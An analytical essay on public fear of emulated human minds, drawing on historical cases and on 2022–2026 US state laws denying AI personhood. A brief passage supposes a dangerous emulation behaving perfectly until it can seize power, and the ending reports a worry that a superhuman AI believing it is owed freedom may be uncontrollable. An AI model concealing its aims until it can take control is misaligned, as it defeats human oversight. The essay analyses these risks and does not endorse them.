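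Contact has been better than argument at reducing fear. In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Pettigrew and Tropp examined why contact reduces prejudice. Learning facts about the other group mattered least, while seeing things from its members' point of view and feeling less anxious about meeting them mattered more. But the anxiety in those studies was mostly unease about an awkward or unpleasant encounter, which is much milder than the fear that a group will take over the country.

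Time spent together can also calm people without making them any safer. Suppose that one emulated colleague in ten is dangerous, and that a dangerous one does something alarming on one day in 100. After 300 quiet days, the chance that a particular colleague is dangerous has fallen from one in ten to about one in 180, so her workmates are right to relax. But if a dangerous emulation would behave perfectly until it had a chance to seize power, the chance is still one in ten after 300 quiet days, even though the workmates will feel just as relaxed.

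Some fears are also correct, and neither conversation nor contact should remove them. The man with $10,000 in savings would still lose most of his income to cheap copies, however much he enjoyed their company. He needs the tax payments or the insurance. The hospital could offer the patient similarly practical protection, for example by requiring a human pharmacist to approve each dose before she receives it.

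## Historical cases of feared groups and technologies

Protestants in Britain also wanted protection before they would let Catholics into public life. Their fear had some basis, since in 1570 the pope had excommunicated Elizabeth I and released her subjects from their duty to obey her. Two centuries later, many Protestants still thought a Catholic might break any promise to them if Rome allowed it. Between 1778 and 1829 Parliament lifted most of the laws against Catholics, and each time it asked them to swear that they were harmless.

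### What an oath could prove

The Catholic Relief Act of 1778 ended life imprisonment for Catholic priests and schoolteachers in England and Wales and let Catholics inherit and buy land, provided they took an oath. They had to swear loyalty to George III, promise to report treason and renounce the Stuart claimant to the throne. They also had to deny that the pope had any civil power in the kingdom, that subjects could depose or murder a ruler he had excommunicated, and that promises to heretics could be broken.

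Someone who thought that promises to heretics were worthless could make this one too. The drafters tried to deal with this by adding declarations, which a liar could make just as easily: that the swearer meant the words in their ordinary sense, that he had no mental reservation and no permission from the pope to lie, and that he would still be bound if the pope later cancelled the oath.

Catholics had unintentionally produced better evidence of their honesty. To sit in Parliament, a man had to take oaths and make a declaration that contradicted Catholic belief. A Catholic who saw nothing wrong with lying to Protestants could have sworn and taken his seat. The exclusion worked only because Catholics would not swear falsely, and they went without seats and offices for generations as a result. That sacrifice made their refusal credible evidence, but it proved only that they would not deny their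 faith for gain, not that they would disobey a pope who told them to break a promise.

An emulation's promise is open to a similar doubt because its owner could undo it. The emulated pharmacist might sincerely promise never to copy herself illegally, and her owner might then edit out the promise or the scruples that made her keep it. Her position is worse than the Catholic's in one respect. He could disagree if the pope told him that his oath no longer counted, but after the edit she might not remember that she had any reason to object.

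The loyalty oath that Catholics swore under the Papists Act of 1778 does not seem to have calmed the public. Many people were more afraid of Catholics than the politicians who passed the Act were. In 1780 Lord George Gordon led a crowd to Parliament to demand the Act's repeal, and rioters attacked Catholic chapels and much of London for about a week.

### Why Parliament gave way in 1829

The next large concession came in Ireland, and oaths had little to do with it. In 1792 Irish Catholics petitioned for partial relief, and the all-Protestant Irish House of Commons rejected the petition by 208 to 23. In 1793 war broke out with France, the government in London pressed for concessions, and within months Catholics in Ireland could vote, though they still could not sit in Parliament. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, recounted this to the Commons at Westminster in March 1829 as a warning that resistance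 decided on in peacetime might be abandoned in wartime (Hansard, *Measure for the Removal of the Roman Catholic Disabilities*).

By then the Catholic Association, led by the lawyer Daniel O'Connell, had organised Irish Catholic tenants to vote against their landlords' wishes. According to Library Ireland's *Catholic Emancipation (1823-1829)*, an older campaigner had suggested electing a Catholic and letting Parliament turn him away, so that the whole country would see how absurd the rule was. O'Connell stood in County Clare in 1828 and won by 2,057 votes to 982. His opponent, Vesey Fitzgerald, wrote to Peel that night, in a letter reproduced in *The County Clare Election, 1828*, that he had the support of all the gentry and hardly anybody else, and that nobody could look at the Association's organisation without alarm. A senior police officer also warned the government that the division was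 starting to affect the police.

Peel, who had opposed Catholic claims for years, now told the Commons that he would not discuss natural rights and that the only question was whether resisting had become more dangerous than giving way. Five million of Ireland's seven million people were Catholics. The government had ruled the country under emergency laws in most years since 1800, and 23 Irish counties were reportedly ready to copy Clare at the next general election.

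The prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, made a similar case to the Lords. He described Ireland as "bordering upon civil war" and said he would give his life to avoid a single month of one. He also complained that the army had nobody to fight, because the Association's leaders were careful not to resist the law openly. They had discussed having Catholics stop all dealings with Protestants, which would have been peaceful and very hard for soldiers to prevent.

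Neither man claimed to have found Catholics more trustworthy than he had thought. Both had a reason to blame necessity, since it let them change sides without admitting they had been wrong. But admitting that a crowd had frightened them was also unflattering, and the timing supports their account.

Argument seems to have won over much of the political class before fear of disorder moved the ministers who were still holding out. Peel pointed out that four of the last five Houses of Commons had at some time voted for relief, that nearly all the talented younger members supported it, and that his own side had lost supporters every year without gaining one. The Commons would therefore not have voted for the harsh laws that a policy of resistance required. Hansard's *Roman Catholic Claims* for 9 March records that the Corporation of London petitioned in favour, although it had petitioned against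 concessions when it last took up the subject more than twenty years earlier. Opinion outside Parliament was less settled, and Hansard also records an Edinburgh petition against the bill with 13,000 signatures.

Parliament combined Catholic emancipation with safeguards. The oath in the 1829 Act, which appears in *George IV: Statutes*, repeated much of the old one and added a promise never to use any new privilege to weaken the Protestant religion or government. Because this promise concerned later conduct, it was closer to the second claim of harmlessness than the first. A separate law raised the property qualification for Irish county voters from 40 shillings to 10 pounds, as *1829 Clare by-election* explains, which took the vote from many of the poor Catholic tenants who had elected O'Connell. Parliament also suppressed the Association. The government thus let rich Catholics take seats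 while reducing the power of Catholics as a group. A law that gave each emulation civil rights but each copy family only one vote would follow the same pattern.

Peel had not consulted Catholics about the terms, partly because a bargain with them might seem to limit Parliament's right to pass new laws about their religion. He asked them to bind themselves for life but kept his own side free to change its mind, so Catholics, the weaker party, still had no assurance that the terms would last.

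Peel also opposed piecemeal concessions because he thought each would give Catholics more power without satisfying them. History partly supports him. The 1778 Act let Catholics buy land, the 1793 Act gave many of them votes, and in Clare they used those votes to demand seats in Parliament. Frightened humans might reasonably expect emulations to progress in the same way, from being allowed to run to owning property to voting. Licensing copies one at a time would make each step less dangerous, but it would not prevent one step from leading to the next.

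Catholic members of Parliament did not overthrow the government or murder heretics, as opponents had feared. But Parliament dropped the special Catholic oath in 1866, and in 1869 it passed a law, with the support of Irish Catholic members, ending the Protestant Church of Ireland's position as the state church. Protestants in 1829 had wanted the oath to prevent exactly that. The change came through ordinary voting forty years later, and few people today would call it a disaster. An emulation's descendants might likewise vote away something their ancestor had sincerely promised to protect. At 1,000 times human speed, forty years of political change could happen in about two weeks.

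The comparison is weakest on numbers. Ireland had 100 of the 658 seats in the House of Commons, so ministers could let Catholics sit there without Protestants losing control, even if Catholics won every Irish seat. If emulations could copy themselves freely and each copy had a vote, they might become a majority within months. Landlords and ministers also knew roughly what Catholics wanted, and some had Catholic friends or relations, whereas nobody would have any experience of living alongside emulations when the first one was created.

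### The Chinese Exclusion Act

The United States restricted Chinese immigrants for much longer, though they were a much weaker group. The 1880 census counted about 105,000 Chinese residents in a population of 50 million. They had no army, almost none of them could vote, and the Chinese government was unable to fight for them. In 1882 Congress banned Chinese labourers from entering the country for ten years, and it later extended the ban, which lasted until 1943.

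Hostility to Chinese workers had several sources. *Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882* points to the hard times of the 1870s. *Chinese Exclusion Act 1882* lists the main complaints that a congressional committee reported among white Americans in 1877: that Chinese workers took American jobs, could not take part in a democracy and refused to learn English. In the Act itself, Congress claimed that the arrival of Chinese labourers endangered the good order of certain places. According to the National Archives' *Chinese Exclusion Act (1882)*, the Act was the first federal law to bar an ethnic group of workers on such grounds.

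Protecting wages was part of the motive for the Chinese Exclusion Act, since it covered skilled and unskilled labourers and miners but not merchants. It cannot have been the only motive, because Congress did not bar the far larger number of Europeans who also wanted work. Nearly 790,000 immigrants arrived in 1882, about 40,000 of them from China. Macmillan's *Chinese Exclusion Act, Chapter 126, 1882* reprints a clause that also forbade courts to make any Chinese person a citizen, and denying citizenship to people who already lived in the country did not protect anyone's wages.

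In 1876 leaders of the main Chinese associations in San Francisco tried to reassure the public. They wrote a memorial to President Grant saying that their people were industrious and had no wish to interfere in American politics or religion. This was probably true, but it did not address the complaint about jobs, and it may even have confirmed the other complaint, that the Chinese would never become part of American democracy.

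Knox College's *The Chinese Exclusion Act* prints part of a treaty beside the statute. In the treaty, the United States also promised to use all its power to protect Chinese residents from ill treatment and to secure them the same rights as citizens of the most favoured nation. This wording suggests that the people mistreating Chinese residents were the ones disturbing local order. White mobs had attacked Chinese districts in Los Angeles in 1871 and San Francisco in 1877, and Congress responded by placing restrictions on the Chinese. If human protesters burned a data centre, a government could similarly blame the emulations, even if they had behaved perfectly.

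Decades of peaceful conduct by Chinese residents did not end the Chinese exclusion laws. Congress repealed them in 1943 because the United States needed China as an ally in the war against Japan. The new law let in only a small number of Chinese immigrants each year, according to the American Social History Project's *The United States Bars Chinese Immigrants*.

Most people who lost their chance to emigrate could go on living in China, but a ban on emulating a person would leave them no way to live on after death. The comparison also understates the economic threat from emulations, because Chinese immigrants needed food and lodging at ordinary prices and could not multiply in an afternoon. The man with $10,000 would have a much stronger economic case against cheap copies than a Californian labourer had against his Chinese competitors. Since Americans restricted a small and peaceful group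 for sixty years on the weaker case, evidence that emulations wish nobody harm would probably do little to win his vote.

### Riots, reform and peaceful campaigns

Irish Catholics gained seats in Parliament after frightening the government, and Chinese Americans, whom nobody in power feared, lost rights. Two cases cannot show that pressure made the difference. Economists have tried to measure the effect of pressure on the next large British reform, the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats to the growing industrial cities and extended the vote from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent.

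From August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent landowners threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The next general election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs favoured and most Tories opposed. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies.

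Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of the seats, after allowing for earlier support and local conditions. Nationally, that share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent between the two elections. Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They describe this as about half of the increase, but it is 5.2 points out of 13.7, or about 38 per cent.

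Aidt and Franck tested whether riots were more common in places that were already turning towards reform. They checked whether the riots could "predict" the previous election, held before most of the riots happened, and found no link. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away also had no detectable effect, which fits the idea that voters reacted to violence they had seen or heard about from neighbours.

They also used the way the unrest spread from the village of Sevenoaks outwards along the roads. Places a longer walk from Sevenoaks therefore had fewer riots, for reasons that should have had nothing to do with politics. The Whig share fell by 2.6 points with every extra day's walk. Estimates based on walking distance and on comparisons between similar constituencies were two to five times larger than the simple estimate, and enough to explain the whole swing to the Whigs.

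These larger estimates are disputed. A later reanalysis concludes that they come from ignoring how the riots' effect varied from place to place, and that the historical evidence supports neither the claim that the riots got the bill passed nor the claim that voters feared revolution. Distance from Sevenoaks is also nearly the same as distance from London, and although Aidt and Franck allowed for ties to the capital, they may have missed some. The simple estimate is safer, and it leaves most of the swing to be explained by other causes. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (Aidt and Franck 2019) examines the vote of March 1831, which the bill survived by 302 to 301, and gives peaceful agitation and mass support a prominent place.

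Similar evidence comes from Africa, where droughts serve as a natural experiment because nobody can cause one for political ends. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a column on this research, estimates that riots driven by drought raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought may also weaken a government in other ways.

The labourers gained very little. Whigs and Tories agreed on suppressing them by force, and the Act gave the vote to people with property, which the labourers did not have. The frightened voters seem to have tried to separate the respectable middle class from the rioters by giving the middle class the vote. Humans who feared unrest among emulations might likewise give the vote to a few rich, well-established ones and nothing to the leased copies.

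The theory that Aidt and Franck were testing fits emulations badly. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites share power when the threat of revolution is temporary. The poor know that the rich will take back a tax cut or a subsidy once the unrest ends, so only something lasting, such as the vote, will satisfy them. Emulations would probably grow stronger every year, so they could wait. Humans would be the ones to want a lasting guarantee, while they still had the power to insist on one.

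Peaceful pressure has succeeded more often than violence, at least among large campaigns. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because many more people will join a peaceful movement, including friends and relatives of the soldiers sent to stop it.

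Critics question how much of that gap is due to nonviolence. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, and peaceful movements that fail early rarely get into a dataset of large campaigns. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data also left out many cases, and that campaigns with rioting but no weapons did no worse than purely peaceful ones. Success has also become rarer, and governments seem to have learned to outlast mass protests. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones.

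The obvious peaceful weapon for emulations is a strike, but it would hurt only if humans had come to depend on their work. Even then, an owner could pause the strikers and restart them from copies saved before they had heard of the strike, which no Irish landlord could do. Large numbers might also impress people less. A march of a million people persuades a government because each person decided separately to join, whereas a million copies of one pharmacist would reflect a single decision. And if humans fear what emulations could do together, a disciplined strike would demonstrate it. Fitzgerald's letter from Clare reads as if he had just watched a similar display.

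### Test-tube babies and clones

Hanson expects people to get used to emulations without such a struggle. In *Seduced by Tech*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people judge an imagined technology by abstract principles, but a technology they can use by what it does for them. Opponents of the first steam trains said the speed would damage passengers' organs and the trains would weaken morals and communities. Passengers found the trains useful and stopped worrying, although Hanson thinks the predictions about morals and communities were roughly right. He expects most doubts about emulations to fade in the same way once humans can talk to them and see their comfortable lives. In another post, *Today, Ems Seem Unnatural*, he compares the current distaste for uploading with early attitudes to in vitro fertilisation.

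IVF alarmed people before it had produced a baby. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that producing test-tube babies was against God's will. In 1974 the biologist James Watson told Congress that all hell would break loose. Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* describes how the US government decided in 1975 to fund IVF experiments only if a national ethics board approved them, but did not set up the board until 1978. American research with human eggs almost stopped.

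Louise Brown was born in England on 25 July 1978. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports a telephone poll of 2,684 Americans taken less than two weeks later. Sixty per cent favoured IVF, 28 per cent opposed it, and 53 per cent said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show a sudden conversion. The Harris result concerned God's will, while Gallup reminded people that IVF would help couples who could not have children. Somebody could have said yes to both without changing their mind. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* objects that some people are rewriting history by playing down how joyfully the public greeted the birth. The centre campaigns against cloning and has an interest in keeping IVF separate from it. Still, The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, which is friendlier to new technology,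 also concludes that the hostile press coverage did not reflect what most people thought.

The public had also had little time to get used to IVF. In August 1978, only one child conceived by it had been born. People had seen a healthy baby and a happy couple, which at once made the main practical fear, that the procedure would produce deformed children, look much weaker. Supporters did try to persuade the public. Dow's *Looking into the Test Tube* studies a British television film about the Browns whose producer wanted viewers to accept IVF and sympathise with infertile couples. But the film aired when Louise was six weeks old, after Gallup had polled Americans.

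*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) compiles 14 Australian surveys of about 1,000 people each, taken as IVF became common.

| Practice | Earlier approval | Later approval |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77 per cent (1981) | 86 per cent (2001) |
| Giving spare embryos to other couples | 45 per cent (1982) | 65 per cent (1993) |
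| Another woman carrying a couple's child | 32 per cent (1982) | 30 per cent if paid, 53 per cent if unpaid (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18 per cent (1993) | 38 per cent (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7 per cent (1993) | 31 per cent (2000) |

Approval of ordinary IVF started high, then fell 8 points in 1982 after bad publicity about discarded embryos. By 2001, when nearly two in every 100 Australian babies were conceived through IVF, approval was 9 points above its starting level, a modest gain for twenty years of success. Approval grew much more for some of the stranger uses, as Hanson would predict. However, attitudes to single mothers and lesbian couples were changing anyway, and approval of paid surrogacy did not grow.

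When scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, 88 per cent of Americans polled said that cloning humans would be morally wrong, according to a Gallup summary. Governments acted on that feeling before anyone had cloned a person. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005 by 84 votes to 34. The United States has no federal ban, though some states have their own.

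American opinion on human cloning has barely changed since 2001. Gallup found that 7 per cent of Americans considered it morally acceptable that year, 16 per cent in 2018 and 9 per cent in May 2026. These polls do not refute Hanson, because nobody has produced a confirmed human clone and he says that opposition sometimes stops people from trying a technology.

Animal cloning is a fairer test, because breeders and pet owners have paid for it for years. The share of Americans who thought it acceptable rose from 31 per cent in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2018, then fell to 27 per cent in 2026. So a technology can be in use for a generation and still seem strange, in this case probably because very few people have ever met a cloned animal or wanted one. Hanson's argument seems to require a benefit that ordinary people can see for themselves, and a service bought by a few wealthy customers does not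 provide one.

Support for a technology also depends on its purpose. In another of Gallup's questions, 59 per cent favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, while 8 per cent favoured cloning that would lead to a birth. People may have had sound reasons for the difference. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals have died young or deformed, so a ban on cloning children could be justified without appealing to disgust.

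Emulation resembles both IVF and cloning. Like IVF, it could offer something many people badly want, the chance to keep a dying parent. Uploading also starts with a better reputation than cloning did, judging by the near-neutral ratings in the Finnish studies. Like cloning, it produces copies of people, and a legislature could ban it in advance. The hardware for a first human emulation would be much harder to hide than a fertility clinic.

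Hanson's old argument that some other country would go ahead fits IVF, since the breakthrough came in England while American research was stalled. Cloning doesn't fit the argument, because no country seems to have wanted human clones enough to make any in almost thirty years, even without a worldwide ban. Countries would have a far stronger motive to make emulated workers, so a ban on emulation would probably be harder to sustain than one on cloning, at least once the workers were cheap.

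A healthy baby also resolved more fears than a healthy emulation would. The birth showed that IVF could produce an ordinary child, which was what people wanted to be sure of. The baby could not copy herself, and she would not compete for anyone's job for about twenty years. A pleasant first emulation would show only that one scan had gone well, and would not address fears about a million edited copies. Railway passengers who had a comfortable ride likewise learned nothing about what trains would do to their villages. People might well accept emulations before anyone knew whether they were safe.

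### Cases that people forget

Hanson's list includes steam trains, cameras, telephones and IVF because people went on to use them. Suppose the public feared 100 new technologies, tried 50 and came to like 40 of those, but rejected the other 50 untried. A writer who looked only at the technologies people had tried would conclude that people overcome their fear in 80 per cent of cases, when the true figure was 40 per cent. Nobody has a list of the technologies that fear stopped, but cloning appears to be one of them.

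The same problem affects the history of feared groups. British schoolbooks cover the Catholics of 1829 because their story ended in a famous law. Between 1609 and 1614, Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity, largely because Christians doubted that the conversions were sincere. The Moriscos had accepted baptism, a much larger concession than an oath, and were still expelled. Peel similarly thought that penalties in Ireland might have kept prominent Catholics from converting, because people distrust a conversion that benefits the convert. People would have the same reason to distrust an emulation that has to seem friendly to keep running.

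Memorable disasters can also mislead people into overestimating the danger. People who fear emulations will think of conquests and slave revolts more readily than of the many minorities who have lived beside a nervous majority for centuries without notable incident.

Few, if any, of these cases were settled by the feared party showing that it was harmless. Catholics swore their oaths for fifty years, but Parliament admitted them when excluding them became too dangerous. Congress relented when it needed China, after Chinese residents had behaved peacefully for sixty years. Infertile couples wanted children, and most of the public supported them. Argument did matter in Britain, where it had divided the governing class so thoroughly that ministers could not rely on Parliament to support repression. But this took more than thirty years, and the people it persuaded were not at risk of losing their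 jobs to Irish members of Parliament.

Self-interest looks like the most promising of these causes for emulations, because it does not require frightening anyone. But it works only if the benefit reaches the people who are afraid. A widow who can talk to her emulated husband every evening has a reason to defend him, and a shareholder has a reason to defend the firm that leases his copies. The man with $10,000 in savings has neither reason, and he is the most likely to sign the petition.

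## Current law and public conduct toward AI systems that seem to have minds

Some American legislators have already denied rights to minds like the emulated pharmacist's, though mostly because of other concerns. In 2022 Idaho became the first state to bar artificial intelligence from legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the law to worries about animals and nature. The law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee about an orangutan that came to Florida after another country had declared it a person, and about a Texas brothel that planned to give its robots workers' rights. She conceded that nobody was seeking such rights in Idaho. The farm industry had brought her the issue because it feared that personhood for animals would disrupt its business.

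Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". That wording covered humans and arguably corporations, so she had to replace the draft within a week. The new version passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

Utah followed in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and the state senate passed the bill without debate. A lopsided vote in a legislature does not show that the public agrees, however. A student had told a committee about a survey in which 60 per cent of Utahns supported protecting the Great Salt Lake by giving nature rights.

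According to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), legislatures in at least nine states have introduced or passed laws of this kind. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of excluded things. The Washington bill, which listed AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases, appeared three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights.

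Other sponsors did have AI in mind, but were mainly concerned with who pays for accidents. In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wanted to stop companies from blaming a driverless car's crash on its software, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Tennessee's sponsors pointed to robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Asked how he knew that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered that humans bear God's image. His is the only one of these reasons that concerns what kind of being a machine could be, and a voter who shared it might reject an emulation no matter how kind she was.

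### Whether an emulation would count as artificial intelligence

Idaho Statutes' *Personhood Status* provides that "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects", among other things, "shall not be granted personhood", but it defines neither term. A lawyer for the emulated pharmacist could argue that her intelligence is not artificial, because nobody designed it, and that she is not inanimate, because she can argue back. He could add that the law only forbids granting personhood, and she wants to keep the personhood she had before the scan. But most people would call a thinking computer program artificial intelligence, and a judge who gave the words their ordinary meaning probably would too.

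The argument about keeping personhood would fail in Utah, where officials may neither grant personhood to 11 excluded categories nor recognise it in them. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but this definition matters only for the last category, which covers any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not human. Biologists sort organisms into domains, and software is not an organism, so this category would not cover an emulated mind. The mind would still have to fall outside the first two categories, artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, which the legislature left undefined.

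The North Dakota Legislative Assembly took a milder step in 2023 with *House Bill No. 1361*, which changed the general definition of "person" in the state's code to exclude artificial intelligence. Liebman points out that this guides courts in reading other statutes but does not forbid AI personhood, which the original bill would have done. A later North Dakota law on contracts, for instance, could use a wider definition.

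Tennessee closed most of the gaps in April 2026. Its new law excludes artificial intelligence, "a software program" and "any type of machine" from the term "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. An emulation is a software program by definition. The original bill would also have excluded software from the terms "life" and "natural person", according to the summary in LegiList's *SB 837*, but the enacted law deals only with "person".

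The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which covers any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computational methods. The pharmacist's lawyer might argue that the word "simulating" excludes her, because the standard definition separates simulations from emulations. A judge would be unlikely to exempt her because of a distinction few people outside the field know. The bill would also declare every AI system nonsentient "for all purposes", so her testimony that she felt pain would have no legal weight.

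A committee's version of a similar bill, published by the Missouri House of Representatives, defines emergent properties as unprogrammed behaviour that "appears to mimic human sentience". Under that wording, a sincere plea from an AI system would count as mimicry before anyone had considered it.

| State | Status | Would an emulation be excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Probably, though the terms are undefined |
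| North Dakota | In force since April 2023 | Probably, unless another statute defines "person" differently |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Probably, and courts may not recognise her either |
| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | In a House committee in August 2026 | Almost certainly, if it passes |
| Missouri | Approved by a House committee in March 2026, with no further action by June | Probably, if it passes |

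Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2, according to LexBlog, but seems to have gone no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that Maynard hoped to bring back some of his ideas, and listed a law about schools as one of the state's few AI rules. The president had told states not to stifle the technology. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, the White House also spoke to a sponsor in Missouri about softening a bill that would make owners responsible for harm done by AI. Bills like these can therefore stall even if nobody in power sympathizes with artificial minds.

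States without such laws do not treat AI as a person either. Liebman knows of only one supposed exception anywhere. At a technology conference in 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to a robot named Sophia, probably as a publicity stunt. A federal appeals court has held that an AI system cannot own the copyright in what it creates, because it is not an author. The new statutes matter because they stop a judge from making an exception. In a state without such a law, the pharmacist's lawyer could bring her to court to answer questions and could ask the judge to make an exception for her, but a judge in Utah would have no power to grant it.

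The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks rights for animals, is challenging that restriction. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the Utah law is vague and unconstitutional, partly because the legislature has taken over a question that belongs to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Rost's main objection is that none of these laws expires or requires a scientific review. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a clause that would make legislators reconsider if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. He overstates when he calls the question permanently closed, since any later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that legislators will reconsider the law's merits. Congress first excluded Chinese labourers for ten years, then kept extending the ban. Because the arrival date of emulations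 is uncertain by decades, a review triggered by the first successful human scan would be more useful than one on a fixed date.

### Property, contracts and office

None of these texts forbids running, copying or speeding up an emulation. They block the higher levels of acceptance but not the lowest.

Suppose Ohio passed its bill and a Columbus hospital ran the pharmacist. She could not own a bank account, a patent or her own saved file. Anything she earned would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated her, in this case the hospital. She could not be a company's director or manager. If her husband were still alive, no court could treat her as his wife. The bill has no separate clause on contracts, but she would not be a legal person, could own nothing and could not be held liable, so she could not make a binding contract or sue the hospital for breaking a promise to her.

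Under the Ohio bill, nobody could lend a new copy the money to buy its hardware, so an investor who wanted its work would have to own the copy. The bill would push the economy away from the one Hanson describes, where copies are free and borrow money, and towards the one Caplan describes, where they are slaves. That change would not help the man with $10,000 in savings.

The bill would also rule out the rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend as a route to peace. An emulation could not post a bond against misconduct, since she would have nothing to deposit. Utah's law has a similar effect because the legislature defined personhood as both rights and obligations, so a court there could not recognise her rights or her duties. The state could seize or erase her after a crime but could not fine her.

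The Ohio bill places duties on the pharmacist's owner rather than on her. An owner or user who directed an AI system would have to supervise it and would be liable for the harm it caused. Calling the system "aligned" or "value locked" would not reduce that liability. This rule is sensible for anyone who doubts that tests can prove good character. It also bears on the fear that a firm will edit an emulation into an obedient tool, because the firm would have to pay for any damage the tool did. But the rule gives the hospital a reason to confine the pharmacist more tightly than her conduct deserves, because her errors cost it money and it gains nothing from her freedom.

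The worry that companies would blame their software is also weaker for emulations than Maynard's driverless car example suggests. A hospital normally has to pay when a human pharmacist on its staff gives a patient the wrong dose, even though she is a legal person. Legislators could apply the same rule to an emulated employee and still let her own property. The rule would fail mainly where a firm passed its work to nominally independent emulations that had no money to pay damages, and compulsory insurance could cover much of those damages.

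Idaho's law has a loophole that Ohio would close. Because the law preserves the personhood of corporations, humans could set up a company, own it on paper and let an emulation make all its decisions. She could then use property and contracts without having any rights of her own, and outsiders might not know who was in charge. Humans who fear emulations ought to prefer that they be required to sign contracts in their own names.

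### What people do for a chatbot

While legislators were writing these laws, some users were treating chatbots as friends. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model used in several of the persuasion experiments, with a newer one. Many users protested that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

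These users did more than answer a survey, and they got a large company to reverse a decision. But they were a self-selected group, and customers also protest when a firm changes a recipe. People can miss a chatbot's manner without believing that it feels anything, let alone that it is safe. The reprieve also lasted only about six months. An emulation's family would presumably fight harder, but if the hospital owned her, they too would depend on the owner's goodwill.

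People's attachment to AI systems also provoked a reaction. Maynard mentioned young people who had harmed themselves after talking with chatbots, and people who wanted to marry their AI companions. Ohio's bill would void any such marriage. People who love a system regard their love as a reason to protect it, but a legislator may take it as proof that the system manipulates people.

In October 2026, New York passed a law that bars companion chatbots from leading users under 18 to think that the chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", or from suggesting that it has a personal relationship with them (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). Penalties could include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

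The law makes good sense for a program that pretends to be a 12-year-old's girlfriend, but it could also apply to an emulated person. If a mother died, a company ran her emulation, and a court decided that the service was a companion chatbot, she could not tell her son that she loved him or that she was his mother. If she did, the state could ask a court to switch her off. New York's legislators presumably did not intend this, and they could easily write an exception for emulations. Somebody would have to persuade them, however, and the emulation would have the most to say, but the law treats her statements about her own feelings as suspect.

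### Suleyman's warning

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants the industry to stop making systems that seem conscious. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he describes today's AIs as "internally hollow" engines for completing sequences and argues that companies must not train them to act as though they had feelings or rights. He criticizes Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on a constitution that calls the model's moral status "deeply uncertain". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Teaching AI It's Conscious?*, Anthropic also interviewed an older model when retiring it.

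Microsoft's AI chief argues that if developers put their own speculation about an inner life into a model's training, the model will repeat it, and they cannot then treat its words as a discovery. Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* reports that he calls this circular reasoning. He also thinks that controlling a system more capable than all of humanity would already be hard, and that it may be impossible if the system believes that humans owe it freedom.

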